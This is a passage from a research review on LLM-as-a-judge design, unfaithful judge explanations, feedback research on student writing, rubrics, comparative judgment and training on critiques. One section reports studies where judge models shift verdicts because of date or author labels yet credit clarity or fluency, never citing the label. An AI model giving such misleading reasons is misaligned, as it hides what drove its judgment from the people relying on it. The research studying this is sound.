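Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where a judge that works through a solution can find an error it would otherwise miss. On safety, a rubric helped more than reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety judgments apply a policy, and the rubric supplied that policy, including when a refusal is correct. Reasoning also made the judge less susceptible to irrelevant influences. When the team padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

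Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to judges' accuracy. Ten recent models marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and switching between low and medium reasoning effort changed it by 0.1 points. The models had been given the correct answers, so they had little left to work out. The researchers also set most of the labels used to measure accuracy by consensus among the judges themselves, which makes differences between judges harder to detect.

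Detailed written instructions changed the kind of mistake the judges made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the wording didn't matter.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences between tasks in what makes one answer better. Reasoning through a proof can reveal a false step, and a judge that finds one should change its verdict. Reasoning about a story rarely uncovers anything so decisive, and it gives the judge more opportunities to emphasise whatever it can describe, much as the students did with jam.

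Training probably matters as well. The *LitBench* judges learned to reproduce another model's explanations, whether or not those explanations led to good verdicts. The reasoning reward models in *Beyond Correctness* were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, which can favour reasoning that helps. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because two of those reward models did poorly on creative writing, and the small Qwen 3 models, which gained so much from reasoning, had learned it from larger models too. None of these teams trained fiction judges to reason by rewarding them for predicting readers' choices, then compared them with otherwise identical judges that answered directly. Without that comparison, the six-point loss in *LitBench* could come from reasoning about fiction or from imitating GPT-4.1.

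### What the stated reasons leave out

A judge can reach a good verdict and still give a misleading account of it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of texts, with a sentence in the prompt giving each text a supposed date or author. The models judged 100 pairs of explanations written for laypeople and 100 pairs of stories from *LitBench*.

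GPT-4o preferred the first explanation in 72% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but in only 42% when the dates were swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels presented it as human work and the second as machine-written, and 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. The judges never mentioned a label in their reasons, and instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

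An old date might be a fair reason to distrust an explanation of a scientific question, but then the judge should have cited it. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be noise with 100 pairs. More importantly, the prompt told the judges to give the verdict before the reason. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict and could only justify it afterward. A judge that reasoned first might have mentioned the label.

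The experiment still shows that when a judge doesn't report an influence, its effect appears in the explanation as praise for some familiar quality. If a date tips the verdict and the judge credits clarity, a model trained on the explanation will learn that the favoured text was clear, whether it was or not. An unspoken response to a narrator's voice could be described as "clarity" in the same way. The explanation would then carry some trace of the tacit quality, but under the wrong name.

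In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judge models compare summaries of a document. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases from the same language model. The team labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older, simpler program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless ones. Even when a judge's verdict stayed the same, its explanation changed considerably.

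The size of this change is hard to interpret. To measure it, Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed (1 − c) / 2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two lists. They report averages of 0.75 to 0.81. If the formula produced those figures, c would average about −0.5 or lower, and two explanations of the same verdict would be nearly opposite in meaning. That seems implausible, and the figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. The team also measured whether the explanations leaned towards the label. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, the most susceptible judge, Mistral-7B, scored 0.43, and three of the five judges scored 0.10 or less. The paper gives no confidence intervals. It is decent evidence that explanations can change while verdicts do not, but weak evidence that they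 shift towards the label.

Their proposed remedy has the judge first write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text to support each one. The judge cannot edit these notes afterwards and must score the summaries from them alone. They tested this by padding one summary with redundant sentences. The padding shifted an ordinary judge's verdicts towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and those of a judge with the same four criteria but no locked notes by 9 to 14. With the locked notes, the shift was at most 2 points.

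Naming criteria therefore made the judges easier to fool, perhaps because judges can mistake padding for completeness. Requiring quotations helped, as it did for the crowd workers, but part of the improvement comes from ties. When the summaries were nearly equivalent, the judges with locked notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, which left fewer verdicts that could shift. Ties were reasonable for paraphrases, but with two competent stories that differ mainly in voice, the same caution could hide the difference that matters.

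### Accurate reasons that do not explain the choice

A judge may describe both texts correctly and still leave out why one of them won. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 language models compared 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate questions, said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity or empathy. Two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for two judges who chose the same winner.

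In one case, nineteen judges compared two plans for working out at home. All of them found plan B more specific, and all eighteen who gave a consistent answer found plan A more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. A judge who prefers A can truthfully write that it is more insightful, but the judges who prefer B would agree, so that reason doesn't explain the disagreement. The two groups differ in how much they value insight compared with specificity, which judges don't typically include in a critique.

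Cao and colleagues estimated these priorities by finding the weights that best predict each judge's choices from its attribute comparisons. The weights were stable when the team re-estimated them on different halves of the data but differed between judges, whose weights had an average correlation of 0.61. One Gemma model weighted following instructions above correctness, and an earlier one weighted empathy above correctness.

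The main study derives its weights from judges' choices, not their written reasons, so it does not test whether judges report their priorities accurately. It also makes judges' perceptions of some important qualities look more uniform than they are. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66% of the time, compared with 92% on harmfulness. Disagreement over facts is thus a matter of perception as well as priorities. Even with all 87 attributes, the weights predicted only about 82% of the judges' verdicts. The rest may depend on attributes outside the list, on combinations that a weighted sum cannot capture, or on chance.

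People showed the same pattern in a much smaller comparison. Seven raters compared 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed with each other on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. The researchers picked these pairs by hand to illustrate disagreement, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

The team then tried to change the judges' priorities to fit human preferences and other reference labels. Giving four judges a rubric of six important attributes raised their accuracy by 1 to 3 points. But each judge's original attribute comparisons now predicted its verdicts less well, by about 3 points. For one judge, accuracy improved even though its estimated priorities moved further from the target. The rubric evidently helped, but not simply by making the judge weigh the six attributes as intended. Setting the weights directly, without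 changing the judge's comparisons, worked better for three of the four judges and equally well for the fourth.

This fits the earlier example of the necromancer stories, where voice was one of the criteria but had too little weight. To pass on her priorities, a critic would have to say how much the lifeless voice matters compared with the weak ending. People rarely write such comments, and it is unclear whether they could do so accurately.

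Judges don't necessarily judge qualities separately just because the qualities have separate names, either. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate the originality of solutions to practical problems. The raters explained each rating in a sentence or two, then rated the solution for cleverness, rarity and distance from everyday ideas. Correlations between pairs of the four human ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so the raters treated the four qualities as related but distinct.

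Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini did the same task. When they first saw three scored solutions, the correlation between their originality ratings and expert scores rose from 0.60–0.67 to 0.74–0.76. But the correlations between their ratings of originality and the other qualities also rose, to as high as 0.99, so their cleverness ratings added almost no information beyond the overall score. A policy trained on such a breakdown would get essentially one score repeated several times, though it would look like detailed advice. Both models are small and now old, and giving all the ratings in a single response may have encouraged this overlap.

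Human critics convey some of their priorities by what they choose to mention. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani et al., 2026) compares human and model critiques of 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for criticism, using three human critiques of each photograph and nine models. The human critiques averaged 54 words. The models' averages ranged from 101 to 151 words when told to write 50 to 150, and two of the strongest models wrote nearly 400 words when given no limit.

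The models commented on almost every aspect of a photograph, while people picked out a few. A model's three critiques of the same photograph also repeated one another more than critiques by three people did. Both differences remained when the prompt asked for critiques of human length. A photographer who reads only that the horizon is crooked learns that this is the main problem, but may not learn this if the critique also covers light, colour, framing and mood.

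A broad critique isn't necessarily worse. Four LLM judges preferred the strongest models' critiques to the human ones, though LLM judges tend to prefer longer text. Thoroughness could even reduce legibility bias if it led a critic to comment on qualities that people skip. But the models' critiques resembled the human ones almost as much when the models had only the photograph's title and description as when they could see it. This suggests that much of what the models write is what people say about photographs in general, though the measures of resemblance were too crude to show that the models ignored the pictures. A policy would learn little about a particular photograph or story from such general comments.

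### Information that never reaches the verdict

A judge may also contain useful information that appears in neither its reasons nor its verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for this information in the activations of open-weight models, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human verdict from these numbers without changing the judge.

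Their main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better on the surface is actually worse. The accuracies are averages over 50 judges, where applicable:

| Method of choosing the better answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's own verdict, averaged over both orders of the answers | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 0.846 |
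| Probe after removal of surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The judges did worse than coin flips because the attractive but inferior answers fooled them. Much of the probe's 0.846 could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 0.799. To test whether the probe had learned more than this rule, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed from the activations everything that nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could account for. The probe still scored 0.686. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts 0.482. The activations therefore contain information about the better answer that the verdicts don't reflect, but 0.686 is a fairer measure of it than 0.846.

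The probe learned from human labels which patterns to look for, and the judges had no such help, so its advantage over their verdicts doesn't show that they knew the right answer and failed to say it. When the researchers trained a probe on other judges and applied it to a new one without using any of that judge's labels, the gain on LLMBar was only 0.08, and on two other benchmarks the probe did slightly worse than the verdicts. They also altered activations during judging, which changed verdicts and reduced the preference for longer answers. This shows that the altered activations affect the verdict, but the researchers say it remains open whether the judge used the information the probe found.

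The gap also depends on the benchmark. Across eight sets of paired answers, the probe's advantage was large where length alone predicted the human choice well and almost disappeared elsewhere. On a sample of ordinary chat comparisons, the verdicts scored 0.616 and the probe 0.631. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, on two benchmarks in Indian languages, reading the activations gave no advantage. That format has no second answer whose length or position could mislead the judge.

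When the gap is large, it can affect training. In one test, the researchers trained a small model using a judge's verdicts on LLMBar as preference labels, and it favoured the better answer in only 46% of held-out pairs. The same model reached 79% when trained on the probe's labels and 83% when trained on human labels. The held-out set had 80 pairs, and the differences were small on a less adversarial benchmark.

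These judges gave only a preference, so their results don't measure what a judge loses by giving reasons. The missing information isn't tacit either, because the better answers in LLMBar are usually better for following the instructions, which any critic can put into words. Most of the hard chat pairs in RewardBench also come from LLMBar, and the Qwen 3 judge improved from 60% to 79% on those hard pairs by reasoning before it decided. When a polished answer ignores the question, writing out reasons can help a judge notice a merit in the other answer that it would miss in a quick verdict, provided the judge has words for that merit.

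## What teachers comment on and what student writers change

A critic may fail to mention a fault that they could describe. Sommers (1982), in *Responding to Student Writing*, discusses a student essay that argued both that the United States must accept nuclear power, though unpleasant, because it has no alternative, and that nuclear power is quite safe and should be the country's main source of energy. These arguments cast doubt on each other, as Sommers explains in a few lines. The teacher missed the problem and instead imposed stock rules on the draft, such as ending the introduction with a thesis sentence.

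Most research on student writing sorts comments by scale. Grammar, spelling and word choice count as local or low-level, while argument, evidence and organisation count as global or high-level. A fault's scale doesn't determine how easy it is to name. The contradiction in the nuclear power essay is high-level but easy to name, while a lifeless voice is hard to name even though a reader may hear it in a single sentence. Evidence that teachers and students concentrate on local faults therefore supports the claim of legibility bias only to the extent that local faults are also easier to describe.

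### What teachers mention

Sommers and two colleagues studied how 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma commented on first and second drafts, and interviewed some of the teachers and students. Most of the comments would have fit another student's essay just as well. Teachers told students to be precise or to think about their audience without saying where the draft fell short, and students said they then had to guess how to revise.

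The comments also didn't show which problems mattered most. One teacher told a student in a single sentence to check the commas and think harder about the subject. On a paragraph about the Super Bowl, a teacher corrected the wording of individual sentences and then asked the student to develop the whole paragraph, which would probably have replaced those sentences. Like the model-written critiques of photographs, which covered almost everything, such comments leave the learner to guess the critic's priorities.

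For comparison, the team ran one essay through Writer's Workbench, a set of 23 programs from Bell Laboratories. Within minutes, the programs had marked spelling and punctuation errors, picked out wordy phrases, and reported on sentence lengths and readability, all of which are easy to name. But Sommers was more struck by how arbitrary and hostile the teachers' comments looked beside the programs' output.

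Sommers's essay gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common these habits were. She later judged that it lacked real students, and Rutz agrees in *Recovering the Conversation*. Sommers analysed drafts and comments as texts and left out what teachers and students had said to each other in class, where "think about your audience" may have had a more specific meaning.

Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford collected more than 21,000 student papers from 300 teachers, according to an account published by Macmillan, and drew a random sample of 3,000 that represented different regions and kinds of college. For *Teachers' Rhetorical Comments on Student Papers* (1993), 26 writing teachers then read the general comments at the beginning or end of each paper. In a blog post of the same title, hterry713 (2014) reports that 11% of the responses addressed the paper's purpose and 6% its audience, a category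 that included tone and voice.

That 6% is consistent with legibility bias, but the study can't show that comments on grammar, punctuation and syntax crowded out remarks about voice, because its readers were told to ignore comments of that kind. It also didn't measure how many papers had a problem with voice that deserved a comment. Connors and Lunsford themselves blamed overwork, incomplete training and heavy curricular demands, which have little to do with the limits of language.

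Larger studies suggest that teachers do not always focus on small faults. *Evolution of Instructor Response?* (Lang, 2018) describes work by Dixon and Moxley on nearly 120,000 comments that teachers made on about 18,000 papers using a rubric. The teachers commented more on higher-level concerns than on individual sentences. They also commented on format, such as citation style, more often than expected, because the rubric gave it considerable weight.

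Lang's own study covered 141,659 comments from five years of one university's writing programme. She compared their vocabulary with two lists of words that writing teachers associated with expert and novice commentary. Few words from either list were frequent unless they also appeared in the assignment descriptions. So what a critic names depends partly on the vocabulary the institution supplies. If an assignment sheet had discussed the narrator's voice, comments about voice might have been more common but not necessarily more useful.

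### What students change

Students act most reliably on small corrections. Gascoigne (2004), in *Examining the Effect of Feedback in Beginning L2 Composition*, followed a teacher's 516 comments through 114 drafts and revisions by 25 beginners in French.

| Type of comment | Number | What students did |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar or mechanics | 334 | 88% corrected successfully, 8% changed wrongly, 3% ignored |
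| Request, such as adding detail | 64 | 32 revisions with a generally positive effect, 28 with a mixed effect, 4 with little or no benefit |
| Praise | 118 | No changes |

Requests for detail led to a clear improvement half the time, while notes about verb endings did so nearly nine times out of ten. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a verb ending is either right or wrong, while Gascoigne had to judge the effect of added detail on a scale. The compositions also averaged only 92 words, in a language the students had just begun to learn, so they left little room for qualities such as voice.

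Gascoigne was repeating a study of more advanced writers. Ferris (1997), in *The Influence of Teacher Commentary on Student Revision*, examined over 1,600 comments on 110 first drafts by 47 university students who spoke English as a second language. By Gascoigne's account, longer comments and comments about a particular passage led to major changes more often than short, general ones. Students usually responded to comments phrased as questions, but with mixed results. They seemed to understand that the teacher wanted something without knowing how to provide it. Fewer than 5% of all changes made the paper worse.

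This conflicts with Sommers, who reports that students quite often followed every comment and produced a draft that was no better, or even worse. But Ferris rated the individual changes students made in response to comments, while Sommers looked at whole drafts, without a count or a scale. Each change can be an improvement while the essay as a whole loses its direction. Sommers's students were also revising essays whose arguments were still unformed, and correcting sentences does little for those.

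Patchan, Schunn and Correnti (2016) studied whether students act on a comment separately from whether acting on it helps. They analysed over 7,500 comments from 351 student reviewers to 189 student authors. Only general praise and identifying a specific place in the text made students more likely to act. Students were less likely to act on comments that addressed "high prose" (clarity and flow, for example, rather than spelling), offered a solution, or softened criticism with praise.

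When students did make the change, the pattern reversed. The revision was less likely to improve the paper if the comment had pointed to a specific place, and more likely to if the comment concerned high prose or substance. A developer who chose critiques by how often writers acted on them would therefore tend to choose some of the less valuable ones.

There are two reasons for caution. First, students chose which comments to act on, so perhaps only the more able ones attempted the difficult revisions, which would make comments on substance look more beneficial than they are. Second, a comment can locate a problem precisely but barely describe it, as when an editor writes "the voice goes dead here." Such a comment might be a good way to convey a tacit quality, because the writer can compare the marked line with the unmarked ones around it.

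Students also choose which comments to act on. In *From feedback to revisions*, Wu and Schunn (2020) found that 185 American high school students were more likely to act on a comment if they understood it and if they agreed with it. A specific solution helped them understand, and praise alongside the criticism helped them agree. A comment like "flat" would be hard to understand, even if the editor was right. In another study, summarised in Peerceptiv's *New research from Dr Schunn*, 107 students received almost 2,000 comments and were much more likely to act on the better ones, and on those that several reviewers had made independently. So a poor comment from one reviewer does less damage than it would if students acted on every comment.

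Comments may nevertheless draw effort away from whatever they leave out. Sommers observed that students were reluctant to change anything the teacher had not marked, even when they sensed that it needed work. *The relationship between peer feedback features and revision sources* provides some statistical support. Students who accepted more of their peers' feedback made more revisions in response to it and fewer on their own initiative, although both kinds of revision predicted better writing. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since students with clear plans of their own may accept less advice. Still, a writer who would have worked on her narrator's voice could plausibly spend that time on her reviewers' comments instead, so qualities that no comment names would get less attention.

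### What carries over to new writing

A student can produce a better second draft just by following the teacher's comments. Training a model on critiques is meant to improve its first attempts, and the nearest equivalent for a student is the first draft of the next assignment.

Wu and Schunn (2021), in *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance*, measured whether writing improved from one essay to the next among 185 students in an advanced English course at two American high schools. Students wrote an essay, reviewed one another's drafts, revised, and later wrote a new essay. First drafts of the new essay scored higher than first drafts of the earlier one, by d = 0.33 for high-level qualities and d = 0.26 for low-level ones, where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. All the students took part in peer review, so ordinary teaching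 could account for some or all of the gain.

High-level qualities therefore improved slightly more. Wu and Schunn think this is probably because the reviewing criteria directed more attention to them. This favours stated criticism, because if the criteria cover argument and evidence, students comment on both, and these need not improve less than spelling.

The researchers then tested what predicted a student's score on the new essay, controlling for the score on the first. Students who made one standard deviation more revisions scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher on high-level qualities and 0.19 higher on low-level ones. Writing more comments for other students was also associated with improvement on high-level qualities, by 0.16. The number of received comments that a student acted on did not reliably predict improvement at either level. However, the total number of revisions included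 those prompted by comments, so acting on comments may still have helped, but with no detectable benefit beyond that of revising in general.

In an earlier study by Li and colleagues, cited by Yang and Schunn (2026), giving feedback also improved students' own performance, even after the researchers accounted for initial ability, whereas receiving feedback did not. A student who looks for faults in someone else's essay practises noticing them, including some she may not be able to put into words.

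The longest dispute about carry-over concerns grammar. In *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, Truscott (1996) argued that teachers of second-language writing should stop correcting grammar altogether. He said research showed that correction did not work, that there were theoretical and practical reasons to expect this, and that correction did harm. The article had 2,480 citations by the time of the interview in Mohebbi's *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*.

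Later results vary widely. In *The effectiveness of error correction*, Truscott discusses 18 meta-analytic reviews, whose overall effects range from −0.155, a slight harm, to 1.16, a large benefit. The most negative estimate is his own, and most of the others are positive and small to medium. Truscott notes that a meta-analysis built on a loose question gives confusing answers. Copying a teacher's correction into the same essay is much weaker evidence of learning than avoiding the error in the next essay, and averaging the two kinds of result would reveal little about either.

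Some studies do find that gains from correction carry over to new writing. In a dissertation by Purnawarman (2011), three groups of students received different kinds of correction and a fourth received none. The corrected groups wrote more accurately than the fourth at each stage and made fewer errors in a new essay. Given this result and the mostly positive reviews, Truscott's claim that correction never helps in any interesting sense looks too strong, although the estimates vary enough that correction may do nothing in some cases.

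The best-known summary of school research is more encouraging about writing quality as a whole. In *Formative Assessment and Writing*, Graham, Hebert and Harris (2015) pooled experiments with pupils up to about the age of fourteen. Feedback from adults raised writing quality by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, and feedback from other pupils raised it by 0.58. These averages combine many forms of feedback, so they do not show which qualities of writing feedback improves.

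Feedback can also lower performance. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 effects from studies of many kinds of task. The average effect was positive, at 0.41, but more than a third of the effects were negative. They proposed that feedback helps less when it shifts attention from the task to the person's view of themselves. Fyfe (2012) identifies the learner's existing knowledge as an important influence on whether feedback helps or harms performance.

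Kluger and DeNisi establish that a learner can receive accurate information about its performance and get worse, so a critique may still do harm even if every word of it is true. The finding isn't specifically about written criticism, since much of the feedback in these studies consisted of scores or simple reports of success and failure. Their explanation also wouldn't transfer easily to language models, because it relies on how criticism affects a person's self-regard.

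### Whether unmentioned qualities get worse

An experiment by Fathman and Whalley, which Gascoigne describes, comes closest to testing this. It divided students writing in English as a second language into four groups that received comments on grammar only, content only, both, or neither. Grammar improved significantly only in the two groups that received comments on grammar. Content improved significantly in all four groups, including the two that received no comments on content.

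In the terms used earlier, this suggests uneven gain without loss. Specific comments on grammar improved grammar more than general comments on content improved content. But students who received comments only on grammar still wrote better content in the second draft, probably because rewriting an essay gave them a chance to reconsider it. Purnawarman's result is consistent with this pattern, since the students whose grammar was corrected also scored higher than the others for overall quality.

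Neither result is conclusive. To detect harm in the experiment with four groups, one would have to compare how much content improved with grammar comments and with no comments. If it improved more with no comments, the grammar comments would have held content back, even though it improved in both groups. Gascoigne's account doesn't give the amounts. Teachers can also discuss content quite easily, so its improvement is little evidence about voice.

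The usual measures could also miss harm. Suppose a student learns that every ambitious sentence gets a red mark. She can reduce her errors by writing only short sentences of a kind she has mastered. Researchers who count errors or score organisation and evidence will record an improvement, but a reader who enjoyed her earlier essays may find the new ones dull.

The classroom research gives good support to the claim that students fix local, nameable faults more readily than they make larger improvements. Sommers and the study of self-initiated revision give some support to the claim that comments draw effort away from what they don't mention. The claim that comments damage qualities nobody can name is mostly conjecture, because hardly anyone has measured such qualities. Measuring them would require a way to score writing without listing what is good about it.

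### Rubrics and their critics

Teachers and researchers most often score writing with a rubric. D. Royce Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) explains that an experienced marker sometimes reads an essay that meets every criterion but is not outstanding, or one that is plainly outstanding but does poorly on the criteria. The marker then has to distrust either the rubric or her own judgment.

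Sadler thought the method itself is often at fault. People who write rubrics choose a few criteria in advance from the many that could matter, and some that matter for a particular essay only become apparent when someone reads it. The listed criteria also overlap, and markers interpret them differently. Adding more criteria makes the list harder to use without guaranteeing that it includes the one that matters. On this view, students need to learn to judge work as markers do, by judging a great deal of it and discussing their judgments. This is consistent with the finding that students learn from reviewing one another's essays.

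Panadero and Jonsson (2020) replied to Sadler and other critics in *A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics* and found that many of the objections rested on little or no empirical evidence. Several applied to particular uses of rubrics, such as rigid scoring sheets for final grades, but not to rubrics that students use to understand what a good essay looks like and to plan their revisions. A student who doesn't know what the teacher wants may gain a lot from even an incomplete list of criteria.

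Both positions can be right, because Sadler's main claim is about measurement and the reply is largely about teaching. An incomplete rubric can be an excellent teaching aid even if it is a poor final measure of quality. The articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues found for stories supplies some of the evidence about measurement that the critics lacked. However, Spangher and colleagues used language models as judges, while Sadler was writing about experienced human markers, who can recognise when an essay is good in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

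Adding a tacit quality to the scoring criteria doesn't solve the problem either. Many American schools use 6 + 1 Trait Writing, a scheme in which pupils and teachers focus on ideas, organisation, word choice and several other traits, including voice. Graham, Hebert and Harris found that it did not meaningfully improve pupils' writing. That result covers the whole scheme and can't isolate the effect of including voice, but it shows that a school can name and score a quality without meaningfully improving pupils' writing.

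### Judging scripts without criteria

Comparative judgment avoids criteria by asking assessors only which of two scripts is better. They don't have to award marks or give reasons. Each assessor sees many pairs, and different assessors see different pairs. A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. If two scripts differ by one point on the resulting scale, an assessor should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time.

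Because these judgments are holistic, the scores can reflect a narrator's voice along with everything else that influenced the assessors' choices. The assessors weigh these influences as they choose, so nobody has to decide in advance how much voice should count.

Researchers usually express the reliability of the scores as

reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores / variance of the scores)

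A reliability near 1 means that the differences between scripts are large compared with the uncertainty about each score. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two scripts, so 100 scripts would need roughly 1,300 to 1,850 comparisons to reach 0.90. Each comparison is quick, but the total work can exceed that of ordinary marking.

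The formula can overstate reliability when software chooses the pairs adaptively. To save time, some systems match scripts whose current scores are close. Chance results in early comparisons then affect which scripts are paired later, and the scores spread out more than they should. Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this can produce a high reliability figure even when the judgments are random. A safer check is to divide the assessors into two groups, calculate scores separately for each group and see whether the two sets of scores agree.

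Validity is harder to establish than reliability. High reliability means that assessors respond to something in common, which could be the quality of the writing, but also its length, neat presentation or the kind of assertive tone that misled crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Researchers can check comparative scores against marks from a rubric, but close agreement may mean that the comparisons capture little that the rubric misses, and if the two disagree, either could be wrong. Researchers can also ask assessors to explain their choices, but people can misreport their reasons or change their judgments when they have to give reasons.

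These weaknesses matter less for research on feedback than for grading. Researchers could randomly assign students different kinds of comments and then run blind, length-matched comparisons of their next essays, like those proposed earlier for models. If essays that improved on every criterion began to lose these comparisons, that would be good evidence that something the criteria left out had gotten worse.

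### How far students resemble models

Students have their own reasons for writing and can reject a comment that conflicts with them. In *Comments on Student Papers*, Bowden concludes from interviews with first-year university students that there are good reasons why a teacher's comments don't lead directly to a better final draft. A student may disagree, run out of time or care more about another part of the essay. A model in training has no comparable purpose of its own that would lead it to reject a bad comment, though it may well fail to learn from one.

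In the case studies of *Final draft feedback in first-year composition*, students paid attention to the features of the feedback that most affected their grades. But students are graded only a few times a term, and those who chase grades still want to be understood and perhaps admired. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score. If the score leaves out voice, the procedure protects voice only through its connections with the qualities that the score includes.

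A model can also receive far more feedback than a student, many thousands of comments compared with about 34 for each student in Ferris's study and about 40 for each writer in the study by Patchan and colleagues. A tendency to neglect unnamed qualities might be too slight to detect after 40 comments but become substantial after thousands. More feedback could just as well reduce the bias. A student who reads "flat" once has to guess what it means, but a model trained on a thousand different stories with that comment can learn what they have in common.

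Finally, classroom studies compare comments with no comments, or one kind of comment with another. Legibility bias depends on a different comparison, between learning from written criticism and learning only from an editor's choices. Classroom studies don't make that comparison because few students would learn much from being told, without explanation, that the second draft was better. But a language model can learn from very large numbers of such choices, so its developers have a real alternative to written criticism. How much they lose by choosing written criticism depends on how training uses it.

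## How a critique changes a model's weights

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by making particular pieces of text more or less probable. Most methods take many small steps of the form

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes text y more probable after prompt x. The number A sets the size of the step, and a negative A makes the text less probable. An editor's comment that the ending comes from nowhere is neither a new story nor a number, so developers have to convert it. They can have a model revise the story and train on the revision, turn the comment into a score, or train the model to write the comment itself. An unnamed quality, such as the narrator's voice, has a different chance of reaching the weights in each case.

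### Imitating the revision

An early method, imitation learning from language feedback, converts the comment into a new text. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried it on summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A model summarises a post.
2. A person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revisions with the comment in view.
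4. A language model picks the revision that best incorporates the comment.
5. Training makes that revision more probable as a response to the post alone.

The last step copies the whole revision, including improvements that nobody requested, which were common. When the team told the model to improve its summaries but gave it no comments, human evaluators preferred the revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time. Comments raised this to 63.9%, and picking among five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Most of the benefit of revising therefore came from what the model had already learned about good summaries, which may include things a critic can't name.

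In the fourth step, the method can overlook qualities that the feedback doesn't mention. In theory, it should favour each revision in proportion to exp(βR), where R is the revision's quality and β sets how much quality counts. Nobody can compute R for a summary, so the researchers substituted the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the revision incorporates the feedback. If two revisions of a story both repair the ending, this probability doesn't show which is lively and which is lifeless. It also worked poorly for choosing summaries. The chosen revision beat a random one 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision.

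For computer programs, the same group had a better way to select revisions. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, collected programs that failed their tests, had people explain the faults, and kept only the revised programs that passed every test. Training on just 78 of these raised the model's success rate on first attempts from 26% to 36%. The comments affected what the reviser wrote, but selection depended only on the tests, so a revision could be kept after ignoring its comment or dropped after following a mistaken one.

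The summary experiment also allows a rough comparison between comments and choices, because the same worker supplied both for each post. After training on revisions, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Using a reward model trained on the workers' choices to pick the best of 64 summaries from an existing model worked better than any of the imitation methods. Combining this selection method with training on revisions gave a win rate of 50.8%, though in a separate evaluation with different competing summaries. Generating 64 candidates also takes much more computation. Still, the workers' choices evidently contained useful information that training on their comments had not captured, as one would expect if critics omit part of what they value.

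Scheurer and colleagues found that training a model on revisions moved it further from its original behaviour than training it on human-written summaries did, which was the opposite of what they had expected. Training on revisions may therefore change qualities that the critique didn't mention.

Constitutional AI follows the same pattern with a model as the critic. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that filter a model's outputs and train on what remains. In this case, the filter is adherence to written principles. Anything the principles leave out has to come from the habits of the model that revises the outputs.

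### Letting a reward choose among revisions

Imitation learns only from the revisions it keeps. The self-distillation method of Song and colleagues also learns from bad revisions, and it uses a reward that is separate from the critique. Call the original prompt x₀ and the first attempt y₀. The model writes its revision, y₁, in response to a longer prompt, x₁, which contains x₀, y₀ and the critique. The instructions forbid any reference to the critique in the revision, because the model will learn to produce this text when there is no critique to refer to. Training maximises

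E[ π(y₁ | x₀) / π_ref(y₁ | x₁) × A(x₀, y₁) ]

where E denotes an average over many attempts. The numerator is the probability that the model would have written the revision without seeing the critique, and training pushes this up or down. A depends on the reward R(x₀, y₁), which scores the revision as a response to the original prompt.

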